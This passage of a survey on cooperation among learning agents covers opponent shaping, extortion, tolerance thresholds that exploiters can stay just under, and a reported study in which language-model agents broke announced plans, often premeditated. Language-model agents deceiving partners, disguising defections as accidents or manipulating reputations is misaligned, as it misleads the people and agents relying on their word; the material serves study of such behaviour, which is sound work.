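Another remedy, opponent shaping, keeps the learner selfish but makes it consider how its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns. The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

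An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change it expects its partner to make next. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) emphasizes that the agent treats Δθ₂ as a function of θ₁, so it accounts for how its own strategy affects what its partner learns.

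For example, suppose an agent and its partner both cooperate half the time regardless of past moves, again with b = 2 and c = 1. The agent can adjust p and q, while the partner can only adjust how often it cooperates, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| | Effect of raising p on the agent's payoff | Effect of raising q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| With one step of look-ahead | +0.5 | −1.5 |

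The ordinary learner lowers both p, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and q, its probability of cooperating after its partner defects, so it moves toward permanent defection. The agent that looks ahead moves toward tit-for-tat. It raises p, because returning cooperation teaches its partner to cooperate, and lowers q even faster, because forgiveness teaches its partner to defect.

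In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. The 2017 paper reports that differentiating through the partner's learning step was crucial for reciprocity to emerge. The original method used the partner's actual parameters, which a real agent would seldom have, but the paper also gives a version that estimates them from the partner's moves.

The same look-ahead can lead to extortion. In the example, an ordinary learner moves towards full cooperation whenever p − q is above 1/2, so the agent could set q to 0 and p to 5/7 instead of 1. Its partner would still learn to cooperate every time, and the agent would then average 1.29 points a round and the partner 0.43, compared with 1 each for mutual cooperation. By Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formula, this is an extortion strategy with a factor of 3. A selfish agent has no reason to settle for an equal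 split unless its partner can resist.

Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat when each was shaping the other's learning, so this result doesn't show that a LOLA agent would treat a simpler learner fairly.

Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner that doesn't look ahead. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to steer its partner without being steered. Each also has to assume a learning rate for its partner, which may be wrong. COLA tries to make the two agents' expectations consistent with what each actually does. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, SOS, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has better convergence guarantees.

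The shaper can also be a third party. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) added a planning agent that saw two learners' moves and then handed out extra rewards and punishments, which it chose by predicting how each learner would update next. The learners initially cooperated a quarter of the time and would have learned to defect without the planner, but over 4,000 episodes it brought them to cooperation. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, while others needed continued intervention. This approach looks more controllable than letting agents shape one another, though the result then depends on whoever sets the planner's goals.

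A language-model agent with fixed weights has no training step for a partner to anticipate, and it changes its play only by reading the record of the match. An extortioner could exploit this adaptation too, but only if the model infers that cooperating raises its score. The small reasoning model that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested usually failed to infer this even against tit-for-tat. Against such a model, an extortioner would often end up with about 1 point a round. A model that reasons better would be easier to extort. If developers later train a model on records of its matches, they bring back the learning step that shaping relies on.

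### Learning at different speeds

In an October 2026 study, Wolfe and Plotkin found that ordinary selfish learners can come to cooperate without look-ahead if there are many of them and they learn at different speeds.

The simulation had 2,500 learners playing the donation game with b twice c. Each learner had its own p and q, kept between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small error rate. At each step, all the learners played one another, then simultaneously moved p and q in the direction that most improved their own average payoff. In one version every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

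With equal rates, the whole population ended up always defecting. With unequal rates, it settled close to generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness of 1/2, and nearly everyone cooperated.

Both populations first lose their forgiveness, and fast learners also lose most of their reciprocity. Slow learners have barely changed by the time most of the others defect. From then on, forgiving defections lowers an agent's payoff substantially because defections are so common, while returning cooperation lowers it very little because cooperation is so rare. In a population of pure defectors, the pressure on forgiveness is 999 times the pressure on reciprocity. So the slow learners that began with high reciprocity stop forgiving but keep returning cooperation. If enough of them remain, cooperating with them begins to earn more than defecting, and the fast learners start to become more cooperative. Forgiveness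 recovers afterwards.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had disappeared. Populations that had learned at unequal rates until then still went on to cooperate when switched to equal, sufficiently low rates, and those that had learned at equal rates still collapsed when switched to unequal ones. By that point, the outcome depended mainly on how much reciprocity had survived.

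In the donation game, a rule is an extortion strategy if it never cooperates after the other player defects and cooperates with a probability between c/b and 1 after the other player cooperates. The slow learners that rescue cooperation are therefore mostly mild extortioners for a while, which fits Hilbe and colleagues' finding that extortioners help populations escape from defection.

Once cooperation was established and average forgiveness neared 1/2, several learners began to return less cooperation, since their partners would probably forgive them. Most of the population responded by forgiving less, and all but one of these learners went back to full reciprocity. The last one oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts. Wolfe and Plotkin also moved random parts of the population away from generous tit-for-tat, 500 times for each version. Reciprocity always recovered when the rates were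 unequal and never when they were equal.

Even when all learners had the same learning rate, small random disturbances in learning led the population to something like generous tit-for-tat. But two noisy learners still ended up defecting, so population size matters. With only ten learners, results were mixed even when learning rates varied, and cooperation was more common when b was larger relative to c.

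These populations contained no agent designed to exploit the others. A player that never learns is the extreme case of a slow learner, and whether it helps depends on its fixed strategy. The slow learners in the simulation were useful because some happened to start out as reciprocators. A designer who wanted this effect would probably have to add slow-learning reciprocators deliberately, and would also have to consider that someone else might add stubborn extortioners. Wolfe and Plotkin note that allowing the full range of memory-one strategies, including more kinds of extortion, could change the course of learning.

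### Learning what a reputation is worth

Learning is harder for an agent that rarely meets the same partner twice. A refusal today affects what that partner tells others, and so how strangers treat the agent much later. An agent that learns by ordinary trial and error has trouble connecting the refusal with the harm that eventually results.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for this. In its version of the donation game, a donor sees the recipient's reputation and chooses how much to give, from nothing to the full amount. The recipient then rates the donor, also on a continuous scale, and the rating becomes part of the donor's reputation. The established players follow fixed norms that depend on both the gift and the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help someone with a bad reputation can be justified.

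The learner observes public behaviour and fits models of how the other players give and rate. It uses these models to calculate how each gift or rating affects one reputation after another and, eventually, its own payoff. Like LOLA, it calculates an indirect effect instead of finding it by trial and error, but the effect runs through other players' opinions rather than their learning.

The method reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, the same as a version with direct access to the other players' rules. Four comparison methods, including one that adjusts rewards according to reputation, settled on a single fixed response wherever the task required telling partners apart, which rules out conditional cooperation.

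Lin and colleagues gave the learner no bonus for cooperating. It cooperated because doing so benefited it under the established norms, which is encouraging as long as the norms are sound. But it also learned to use its ratings of others to steer the population to its own advantage. With worse norms, or with several such learners rating one another, a learner could use the same skill to damage a rival's reputation or protect an accomplice's.

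## Tolerance thresholds and defection kept just below them

Because of errors, a cooperator has to tolerate some apparent defection. If 5% of a well-meaning partner's moves go wrong, the partner has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 rounds without seeming to defect. An agent that punished every apparent defection would soon be caught in the runs of retaliation that trouble tit-for-tat. Many rules therefore tolerate defection below a set limit, but a partner who knows the limit can defect on purpose and stay just under it.

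### What the limit counts

| What the rule counts | Example | When it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive defections | Tit-for-two-tats | Unless the partner has just defected twice in a row |
| Defection rate | HardMajority | While the partner has cooperated more often than it has defected |
| Difference in defections | Cumulative reciprocity | While the partner's defections exceed the agent's own by no more than a fixed number |
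| The agent's own payoff | Consequentialist conditional cooperation | While its average payoff stays above a set value |
| Cooperators in a group | Group threshold rule | If enough of the other members cooperated last time |

*Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) defines HardMajority as opening with defection. Champion's program from Axelrod's second tournament also uses a rate, but it opens with cooperation and has a looser limit.

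Suppose an agent never retaliates as long as its partner defects in no more than a fraction θ of rounds. A partner that defects in exactly that fraction gets 5 points in those rounds and 3 in the others, while the agent gets 0 and 3. So the partner averages 3 + 2θ points a round and the agent 3 − 3θ.

| Tolerated share of defections | Exploiter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 2.85 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
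| 40% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 4.33 | 1 |

In the last row, the victim would do just as well by always defecting. It's easy to set a tolerance that high by accident. A rule that retaliates only after k defections in a row lets a partner defect in k − 1 of every k rounds, so tit-for-two-tats belongs in the 50% row and "tit-for-three-tats" in the 67% row.

After round 25, Champion's program tolerates defections by any partner with a cooperation rate of at least 60%, so it belongs in the 40% row. According to Knight and colleagues, it cooperates unconditionally for the first ten moves and plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. A partner could therefore defect in the first nine rounds, cooperate in the next sixteen, and reach round 26 with a cooperation rate of 64% and no retaliation.

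A partner can also save its defections for later, because the cooperation rate is calculated over all rounds so far. After 25 rounds of cooperation, it can defect 16 times in a row and still have a rate above 60%.

The best steady plan against this program is to cooperate in exactly 60% of rounds, the lowest rate it tolerates. If a partner cooperates slightly less often, the program begins to retaliate after about 40% of defections, and the average payoff for a partner that spaces its defections out falls from 3.8 to about 3.3.

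### Limits on the agent's own payoff

Counting defections requires seeing them. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed a rule for agents that can't observe their partner's actions, or can't easily tell which actions count as defection. The agent watches only its own rewards. It first learns a cooperative policy, by training with a reward that includes its partner's, and a selfish one, by training on its own reward alone. It then cooperates while its average reward is above

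T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is what it earns when both cooperate, ρ_CD is what it earns when it cooperates with a defector, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its leniency.

Their theorem gives two long-run guarantees for games where average rewards converge regardless of the starting point. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the payoff of mutual cooperation. If the partner's policy leaves the agent with less than T, the partner gets no more than the payoff of mutual defection.

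Neither guarantee covers a partner who keeps the agent's average payoff just above T. In the prisoner's dilemma ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so T is 3(1 − α). If the partner defects in a share θ of rounds, the agent averages 3 − 3θ, which stays above T as long as θ is below α. The leniency setting α is therefore the share of defections the agent will tolerate, and a partner who knows it can average almost 3 + 2α. With α at 5%, the value in one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's examples, the partner averages about 3.1 points and the agent about 2.85. Occasional defection thus gives the partner a higher average than either constant cooperation or constant defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer's conclusion that the rule makes cooperation better than defection for the partner in the long run is true only if the alternative is to defect all the time.

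A partner can also use past cooperation to offset later defections. With α = 10%, T is 2.7, and a partner that has cooperated for 90 rounds can defect ten times in a row before the agent responds. The defections bring the agent's average down to exactly 2.7, so it defects in round 101. If the partner cooperates in that round, the agent gets 5 points, its average rises to 2.72, and it goes back to cooperating. Over the 101 rounds, the partner collects 320 points, compared with 303 if both had always cooperated, and the agent collects 275. One cooperative round thus restores cooperation after ten defections, a kind of repair that Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

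Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments also showed that rewards can take a long time to reveal a defector. In their version of the video game Pong, scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from its opponent, so the players do best together by never scoring. Against the payoff-watching agent, a partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. They then changed the penalty to 20 points with a probability of one in ten, which kept the expected loss at 2. In games of 1,000 steps, the partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting.

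A rival rule did not have this problem. It estimates a partner's gain from each uncooperative action and adds it to a running debt. Once the debt passes a limit, the agent defects for long enough to cancel it. With this rule, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating in the risky game. But the rule requires observing the partner's actions and accurately predicting their effects, which the payoff-watching agent was designed to avoid.

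### Keeping a running balance

If an agent tolerates defections up to a fixed rate, the number its partner can get away with grows with the length of the match. A rule that limits the difference between the two players' total defections can cap that number. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes one such rule, called CURE. A CURE agent cooperates as long as its partner's total defections exceed its own by no more than Δ, its tolerance level.

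The cap on the partner's lead follows from the payoffs. When only one side defects, its defection count rises by 1 and its score by 5, relative to the other side's. The gap in points is therefore always five times the gap in defections. Without errors, the gap in defections can't exceed Δ + 1, so the partner can't lead by more than 5(Δ + 1) points. For tit-for-tat, Δ is 0, so the limit is 5 points.

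With Δ = 2, a partner can defect twice without retaliation. After that it effectively faces tit-for-tat, and further defections don't benefit it in a long match. If it cooperates for the rest of the match, the agent loses 6 points, whether the match lasts 50 rounds or 5,000. An agent that instead tolerated a 10% defection rate would lose 15 points in the shorter match and 1,500 in the longer one. Under CURE, mutual cooperation doesn't allow the partner any more defections, because it leaves the difference in defections unchanged.

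In short matches, a fixed limit on the number of defections loses its advantage over a limit on their rate. An agent that allows two defections in ten rounds without retaliating is in effect allowing a 20% defection rate, and its partner can defect twice more against each new victim.

Li and colleagues prove that CURE and its partner always end up with equal long-run average payoffs, even when both players make errors. Tit-for-tat doesn't achieve this against a permanent defector, because it repays each accidental cooperation with a deliberate one. CURE instead keeps defecting until the balance is back within its tolerance. The proof assumes that the partner errs as often as the agent does. A defector that never made errors would still gain 5 points each time the agent cooperated by mistake.

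Two CURE players also mostly keep cooperating despite errors. By Li and colleagues' formulas, with Δ = 1 and a 1% error rate, they cooperate 98.7% of the time and average about 2.99 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. When CURE plays against win-stay, lose-shift, however, the four possible outcomes occur equally often, so each player averages only 2.25.

In simulated populations, CURE took over from 14,641 competing memory-one strategies with the usual payoffs, but win-stay, lose-shift took over when the reward for mutual cooperation was raised from 3 to about 3.7 or more. When there are errors, unconditional cooperators can spread among CURE players, as they can among tit-for-tat players, because they do slightly better against CURE than CURE does against itself.

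People may keep a similar balance. Li and colleagues had 172 people play at least 20 rounds in pairs, half of them with a 10% chance that any move would be reversed. In the games with errors, CURE with Δ = 3 was the only one of eight strategies that predicted every choice of a substantial number of players. But the screen showed players how often each side had cooperated so far, which is nearly the number CURE uses, so the experiment may have encouraged them to keep this balance.

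### Earning cooperation by acting alike

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter counter, called CORE, in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*. It keeps a score that starts at 0 and rises to at most K. The score goes up by one when both players make the same move and down by one when they make different moves. CORE cooperates only when the score is at K, and if the players' moves then differ, the score drops straight to 0.

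A single defection against CORE is followed by K rounds of mutual defection while the score recovers. In the donation game, the defector saves the cost c once and then loses b − c in each of those rounds, so it gains nothing overall if K is at least c/(b − c), which is Zhang and colleagues' condition for CORE to be an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the K rounds, so it only breaks even when K = 1.

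Unlike CURE, CORE doesn't cap its total loss. A permanent defector matches CORE's defections, which brings the score back to K and lets the defector exploit CORE again every K + 1 rounds. CORE is protected because this strategy earns the defector few points. With K = 5, the defector averages 1.67 points a round and CORE averages 0.83.

Raising K makes defection less attractive but accidents more damaging, since each accident also sets off K rounds of mutual defection. Zhang and colleagues had 50 versions compete, with K from 1 to 50, and a moderate value did best. In other simulations, CORE lost narrowly to CURE when only those two were present. CORE did better once unconditional cooperators could enter, because these cooperators can spread among CURE players and CORE exploits them.

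CORE opens with defection, and an unconditional cooperator never matches that, so without errors the score stays at 0 and CORE collects 5 points in every round. CORE never settles into cooperation with tit-for-tat either. Tit-for-tat copies CORE's defections until the score reaches K, then defects once more just as CORE finally cooperates, which resets the score to 0. With K = 5, each of them averages 1.43 points per round. CORE looks suitable for populations where most agents already use it, but much less so for an agent that has to work with whatever partners it meets.

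### Defections that pass for accidents

The exploiter described so far uses up the defections that the rule explicitly tolerates. It can also defect rarely and irregularly enough that its defections look like a cooperative partner's accidents.

Suppose an honest partner appears to defect by accident in 5% of rounds, and a dishonest one adds deliberate defections to bring the total to 15%. The agent starts with even odds that its partner is dishonest and updates them every round. A defection is three times as likely from the dishonest partner, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A cooperative move multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, so it takes roughly ten cooperative moves to cancel one defection. The agent decides when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which keeps the risk of condemning an honest partner, or of clearing a dishonest one, at about 5%.

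The average time to a decision is the expected evidence needed divided by the evidence per round. When the partner really is dishonest, this is

0.9 × ln 19 / (0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95)) ≈ 38 rounds.

In that time the partner deliberately defects about four times, gaining around 8 points, while the agent loses around 11. Clearing an honest partner takes longer, about 52 rounds.

A partner that cheats less often can get away with more defections before it is caught. If it appears to defect only 8% of the time, a test designed to tell 8% from 5% needs about 330 rounds, which leaves time for about ten deliberate defections instead of four. If the agent keeps using the original test, a partner at 8% passes about two times in three. This is because the original test has an unintended tolerance threshold of 9.2%, and any rate below that moves the odds, on average, towards judging the partner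 honest.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an honest partner will be falsely convicted. If the risk is 5% per test, an honest partner has about a 40% chance of at least one false conviction in ten tests.

The pattern of defections can be more informative than their number. DBS, a program that did well in Harper and colleagues' noisy tournaments, uses this pattern. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) explains that DBS works out the rule its partner seems to follow and watches for moves that break it. It ignores the first few exceptions, but if they continue, it treats them as a change in the partner's behaviour and revises its model.

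Nine versions of DBS played in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a 10% error rate. The best came third, behind two programs that had teams of other programs feeding them points. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd, so tolerating one more defection helped very little.

Au and Nau point out that DBS works because most programs in such competitions behave predictably. A partner familiar with DBS could defect once, cooperate until that defection was no longer recent, and then defect again. Each defection would look like the accidents that DBS is designed to forgive. Au and Nau also believe that no communication protocol can reliably identify accidents between agents that don't fully trust each other.

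### Punishing on statistical evidence

Economists met this problem in the relationship between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer can't see. Good work sometimes fails and poor work sometimes succeeds, so a single bad result proves nothing. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed what he called review strategies:

1. For R periods, the employer pays the agreed wage whatever happens.
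2. The employer then counts the successes. The worker passes if the total is no more than B below what full effort would produce on average.
3. After a pass, a new review begins. After a fail, the two sides behave selfishly for a number of periods proportional to R, and then start again.

Random variation in the total grows with the square root of R. Radner lets B grow faster than that, so an honest worker almost never fails a long review. But B still grows more slowly than R itself, so the slack per period shrinks towards zero. If both sides are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to full efficiency in equilibrium. Radner's earlier paper, *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981), has a similar result for long relationships with a fixed end, where each side comes close to its best reply.

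The same idea applies to an agent that expects a 5% error rate. The table shows how many deliberate defections a partner can add to its accidental ones under different rules. The review's margin is half of R to the power 0.6, one choice that fits Radner's conditions.

| Rule | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10% | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| One review covering the whole match | 8 | 32 | 126 |
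| Hutter's forgiving rule | 4 | 14 | 44 |
| CURE with Δ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

(The CURE row assumes that both players make the same number of errors, so the errors cancel out.) The agent loses 3 points from each of these defections. A fixed percentage is hard to justify in a long match, because the agent has enough evidence to demand much more but doesn't use it.

Radner notes that reviews also have a loophole. A worker who has already met the quota can coast until the review ends, and one who can no longer meet it may as well stop trying. In a 100-round review that allows 13 defections, a partner with five accidental defections after 92 rounds can defect in all of the last eight and still pass. Radner suggests rewarding work beyond the quota and imposing longer penalties for larger shortfalls.

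Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce, only the market price, which also drops when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

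In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows it. When the price is low, they infer that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway because otherwise producing a little extra would become profitable. The punishment doesn't depend on anyone believing that a firm cheated, so disguising a defection as bad luck doesn't prevent the price war.

The added risk of a price war deters a firm from raising its output. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains 2 points, and k rounds of mutual defection lose 2k, so a defection has no expected net gain if it raises the probability of punishment by at least 1/k. If the limit is fixed and known, defections within it don't raise that probability at all, so partners can use up the whole allowance.

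This kind of deterrence requires sometimes punishing innocent partners. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that even the best trigger price generally leaves firms producing more than would maximise their joint profit. Their output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes more variable or the number of firms grows.

Outcomes are worse when neither side can observe the other's effort. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) considers two partners who see only whether their joint project succeeded. Each values a success at 1 and loses q times the square of its own effort. With q = 2.8, they would average 0.36 each at full efficiency and 0.27 if they played only once. If they discount the future at all, however slightly, no equilibrium gives them an average above 0.30, so repeated play achieves at most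 about a third of the possible gain.

They explain that a partner whose effort nobody can see must be rewarded after good results as well as punished after bad ones. An employer can fund the reward when only the worker's effort is hidden, but when both partners' efforts are hidden, both need rewarding at once, and full efficiency leaves nothing to reward them with. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) shows that efficient cooperation becomes possible again if the partners don't discount the future. Two software agents that share a task and see only whether it succeeded would be in much the same position, so logging each agent's contribution might help more than a cleverer rule for punishing failures.

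### Limits in groups

In a group, an agent usually can't punish one member without hurting the rest. A common rule is to cooperate in the first round, and in each later round only if enough other members cooperated in the round before.

Suppose ten agents can each contribute 1 point per round to a common fund, which triples the contributions and divides them equally. Each contribution then gives everyone 0.3 points, and if all ten contribute, each gains a net 2 points. To allow for accidents, each agent keeps contributing as long as at least seven of the other nine do. Two agents can then stop contributing permanently. They each get 2.4 points a round, while the other eight get a net 1.4 and keep contributing because each knows that stopping would make the other contributors stop too.

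The free riders also use up the group's tolerance for mistakes. With ten contributors and a 1% error rate, cooperation breaks down only when three slip in the same round, about once in 9,000 rounds. If two of the ten are permanent free riders, a single slip by anyone else is enough, which happens about once every 13 rounds. The group can still seem stable until someone slips.

If members cooperate only when everyone contributes, no defector is tolerated, but one mistake can end cooperation. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies a more robust rule, which is to cooperate only after rounds in which all members did the same thing. After an accidental defection, everyone defects for one round and then cooperation resumes. A permanent free rider gets 2.7 points every second round and nothing in between, which averages 1.35 and is less than the 2 it would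 get by contributing.

Another option is to respond by degrees. Proportional tit-for-tat, one of the rules in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other members who cooperated last time. This leaves defectors no margin to exploit, but it also allows no forgiveness. If one of the ten never contributes, the others' rate of cooperation falls by a ninth every round, so it halves about every six rounds. The study also found that the evolutionary success of such rules depends heavily on group size.

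Li and colleagues extended CURE to groups of four. It guarantees that the agent does as well as the average of the other members, but this doesn't necessarily stop an individual member from free riding.

### Making a limit harder to use

A tolerance limit can be improved by making retaliation increase gradually instead of starting suddenly at the threshold. Past its 60% limit, Champion's program already retaliates with a probability equal to the partner's defection rate, and it could do so from the start. An honest partner with a 5% error rate would lose little, since only one accident in twenty would bring a single round of retaliation. An exploiter that spaces out its defections at a steady rate would do best by defecting in a third of all rounds. It would then average 3.33 points and the program 2.22, compared with 3.8 and 1.8 under the original rule, which is a clear improvement but far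 from full protection.

Gradual punishment can be inefficient when the evidence is noisy. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a post on an economics blog, quotes David Pearce on why a mild punishment for a wider range of results is generally less efficient than a severe one for only the worst, because the wider range does a poorer job of separating good behaviour from bad. Gradual punishment therefore makes most sense when the agent can see individual defections and is unsure only about the reasons for them.

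A random, secret limit can make defection risky even when an agent may forgive many defections. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, and the agent defects forever once its partner exceeds it. With δ = 0.95, this permanent retaliation takes 38 points from the partner on average. The partner's first deliberate defection has a one in ten chance of triggering it, so the expected loss is 3.8 points, against a gain of 2. With a known limit of five, the partner could safely defect five times and gain 10 points.

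The same uncertainty hurts honest partners. A match with δ = 0.95 lasts 20 rounds on average, so a partner with a 5% error rate makes about one mistake per match and faces permanent retaliation in roughly one match in ten. A milder punishment would spare more of these partners but deter fewer deliberate defectors. Generous tit-for-tat makes the same tradeoff by forgiving each defection with some probability, and deterrence fails when that probability reaches one third.

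A secret limit offers less protection if it is fixed. A partner can find it by gradually defecting more often until the agent responds, and it loses little by doing so if the response is mild. Many deployed agents may be copies of one program, so a partner that finds the limit once could use it against all of them. Drawing a new limit for each match prevents the partner from reusing what it learned.

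A longer memory helps only if the rule uses the extra evidence to become stricter. Under a fixed percentage, it makes exploitation worse, because a partner that has cooperated for many rounds can then defect more times before exceeding the limit. Counting only recent rounds prevents this, but the partner can defect again each time an old defection leaves the window. A rule that forgives two defections in any 20 rounds therefore allows a 10% defection rate indefinitely. CURE avoids both problems because it permanently counts every defection and gives no credit for mutual cooperation. This makes it the safest of these rules in a long match with one partner whose moves the agent can see.

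## Announcements that hide what an agent will do

The agents discussed so far judge their partners by moves or payoffs. Language-model agents also tell one another what they will do, so a defector can try to win a partner's cooperation by promising to cooperate.

### Why a promise carries little information

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and can't be verified. A promise to cooperate before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Whether or not the player making it means to keep it, that player wants its partner to cooperate, because the partner's cooperation raises its score from 0 to 3 if it cooperates and from 1 to 5 if it defects. Both kinds of player therefore make the same promise, and the partner can't use it to tell them apart. Even if the partner believed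 the promise, it would score more by defecting.

Talk is more informative when a false announcement would gain the speaker nothing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk is sometimes credible but doesn't generally lead to efficient outcomes. Experiments with people support this. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with observation of past moves in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Messages were more effective than observation in games where players had reason to mean them, and less effective in the others.

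Talk is more useful when a game is repeated, because a partner can check whether each promise was kept and because the players may need to coordinate a fresh start. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection with δ = 0.9, and one proposes that both cooperate from the next round. Accepting gains 20 points on average if the proposal is sincere and loses 1 point if it's a trick, so the proposal is worth accepting if there is at least a 5% chance that the other player means it.

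Tit-for-tat ignores such proposals and stays stuck until one of the players makes an error. It also ignores apologies and promises to reform. A defector faces defection until it has actually cooperated, so without errors it never gets more than 5 points ahead. A liar can take 5 points every round from an agent that believes every promise.

A compromise is to play tit-for-tat but accept a promise after a defection with some probability b. A defector loses nothing by promising, so it will always promise. The rule then works exactly like generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness probability b, so b can be at most one third, the same limit as for that strategy.

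### Private plans and public announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether language models keep their announcements and whether they plan in advance to break them. Five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced their actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements.
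3. Each agent saw all the announcements, along with its own plan, and chose its action.

After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw these ratings again when they planned the next round.

The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Eighteen conditions had five copies of one model, and 108 had a mix of two models. Each of the 126 conditions had 20 trials, for a total of about 126,000 choices. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in single-model groups.

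| Game | What the agents choose | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
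| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when everyone loses if nobody does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

The rates run from 0% for Claude in the weakest-link game to 98.6% for Llama in the bar game. (The paper's conclusion attributes this whole range to one model, which contradicts its results.) The weakest-link game is also the one in which an agent has the least to gain from a false announcement, because others' extra effort doesn't benefit an agent that makes little effort itself.

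Across these 18 conditions, about 79% of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. The share was above 99% for GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma, but 4.5% for GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where agents mostly announced what they had planned and then did something else.

A written plan may not reveal why the model acted as it did. Shi and colleagues point out that the model generates the plan as text, and they call their measure self-reported premeditation. The design may also have raised the figure in two ways. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which could suggest that the two might differ, and each agent saw its plan again before acting.

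Agents that break their promises sometimes rely on other agents to keep theirs. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 60% of the Claude agents said they would volunteer, but no agent volunteered in any of the 20 trials, so every agent lost 5 points. Nobody volunteered in the Llama groups either, although 98% of their agents had promised to.

### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

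Shi and colleagues found four patterns over the ten rounds:

- **Constant deception.** GPT broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and Llama broke at least 95% in the bar game.
- **A quick move to honesty.** In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, then between 12% and 28%. In the public goods game, GPT fell from 97% to 5% and Claude from 100% to 8%.
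- **A gradual decline.** Llama fell from 72% to 10% in the weakest-link game, and Claude from 95% to 41% in the tragedy of the commons.
- **Increasing deception.** GPT rose from 10% to a peak of 38% in the volunteer's dilemma.

More honest announcements didn't always mean more cooperation. In the public goods game, each agent starts with five tokens, and contributions can be calculated from average payoffs. Claude agents gave nothing in the first round but about two tokens each in the last. GPT agents gave about one token each in the second round and almost none by the end, when they were nearly always truthful about their plans to free ride.

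The same distinction is clearer in the diner's dilemma, a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but an agent always gains 3.8 points by ordering the expensive dish. GPT agents promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points each. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99. Both models acted against nearly all their announcements, but only GPT's false announcements concealed defection.

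The agents' trust ratings did not reflect this difference. Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly, yet they rated their trust in one another at an average of 1.07 out of 5, lower than the 1.17 in the GPT groups. An agent that looked only at actions would have treated the two groups very differently.

### When models read announcements differently

Mixing models produced large payoff gaps in the diner's dilemma. These are the averages when the lone agent announced first:

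| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's payoff | Others' average payoff |
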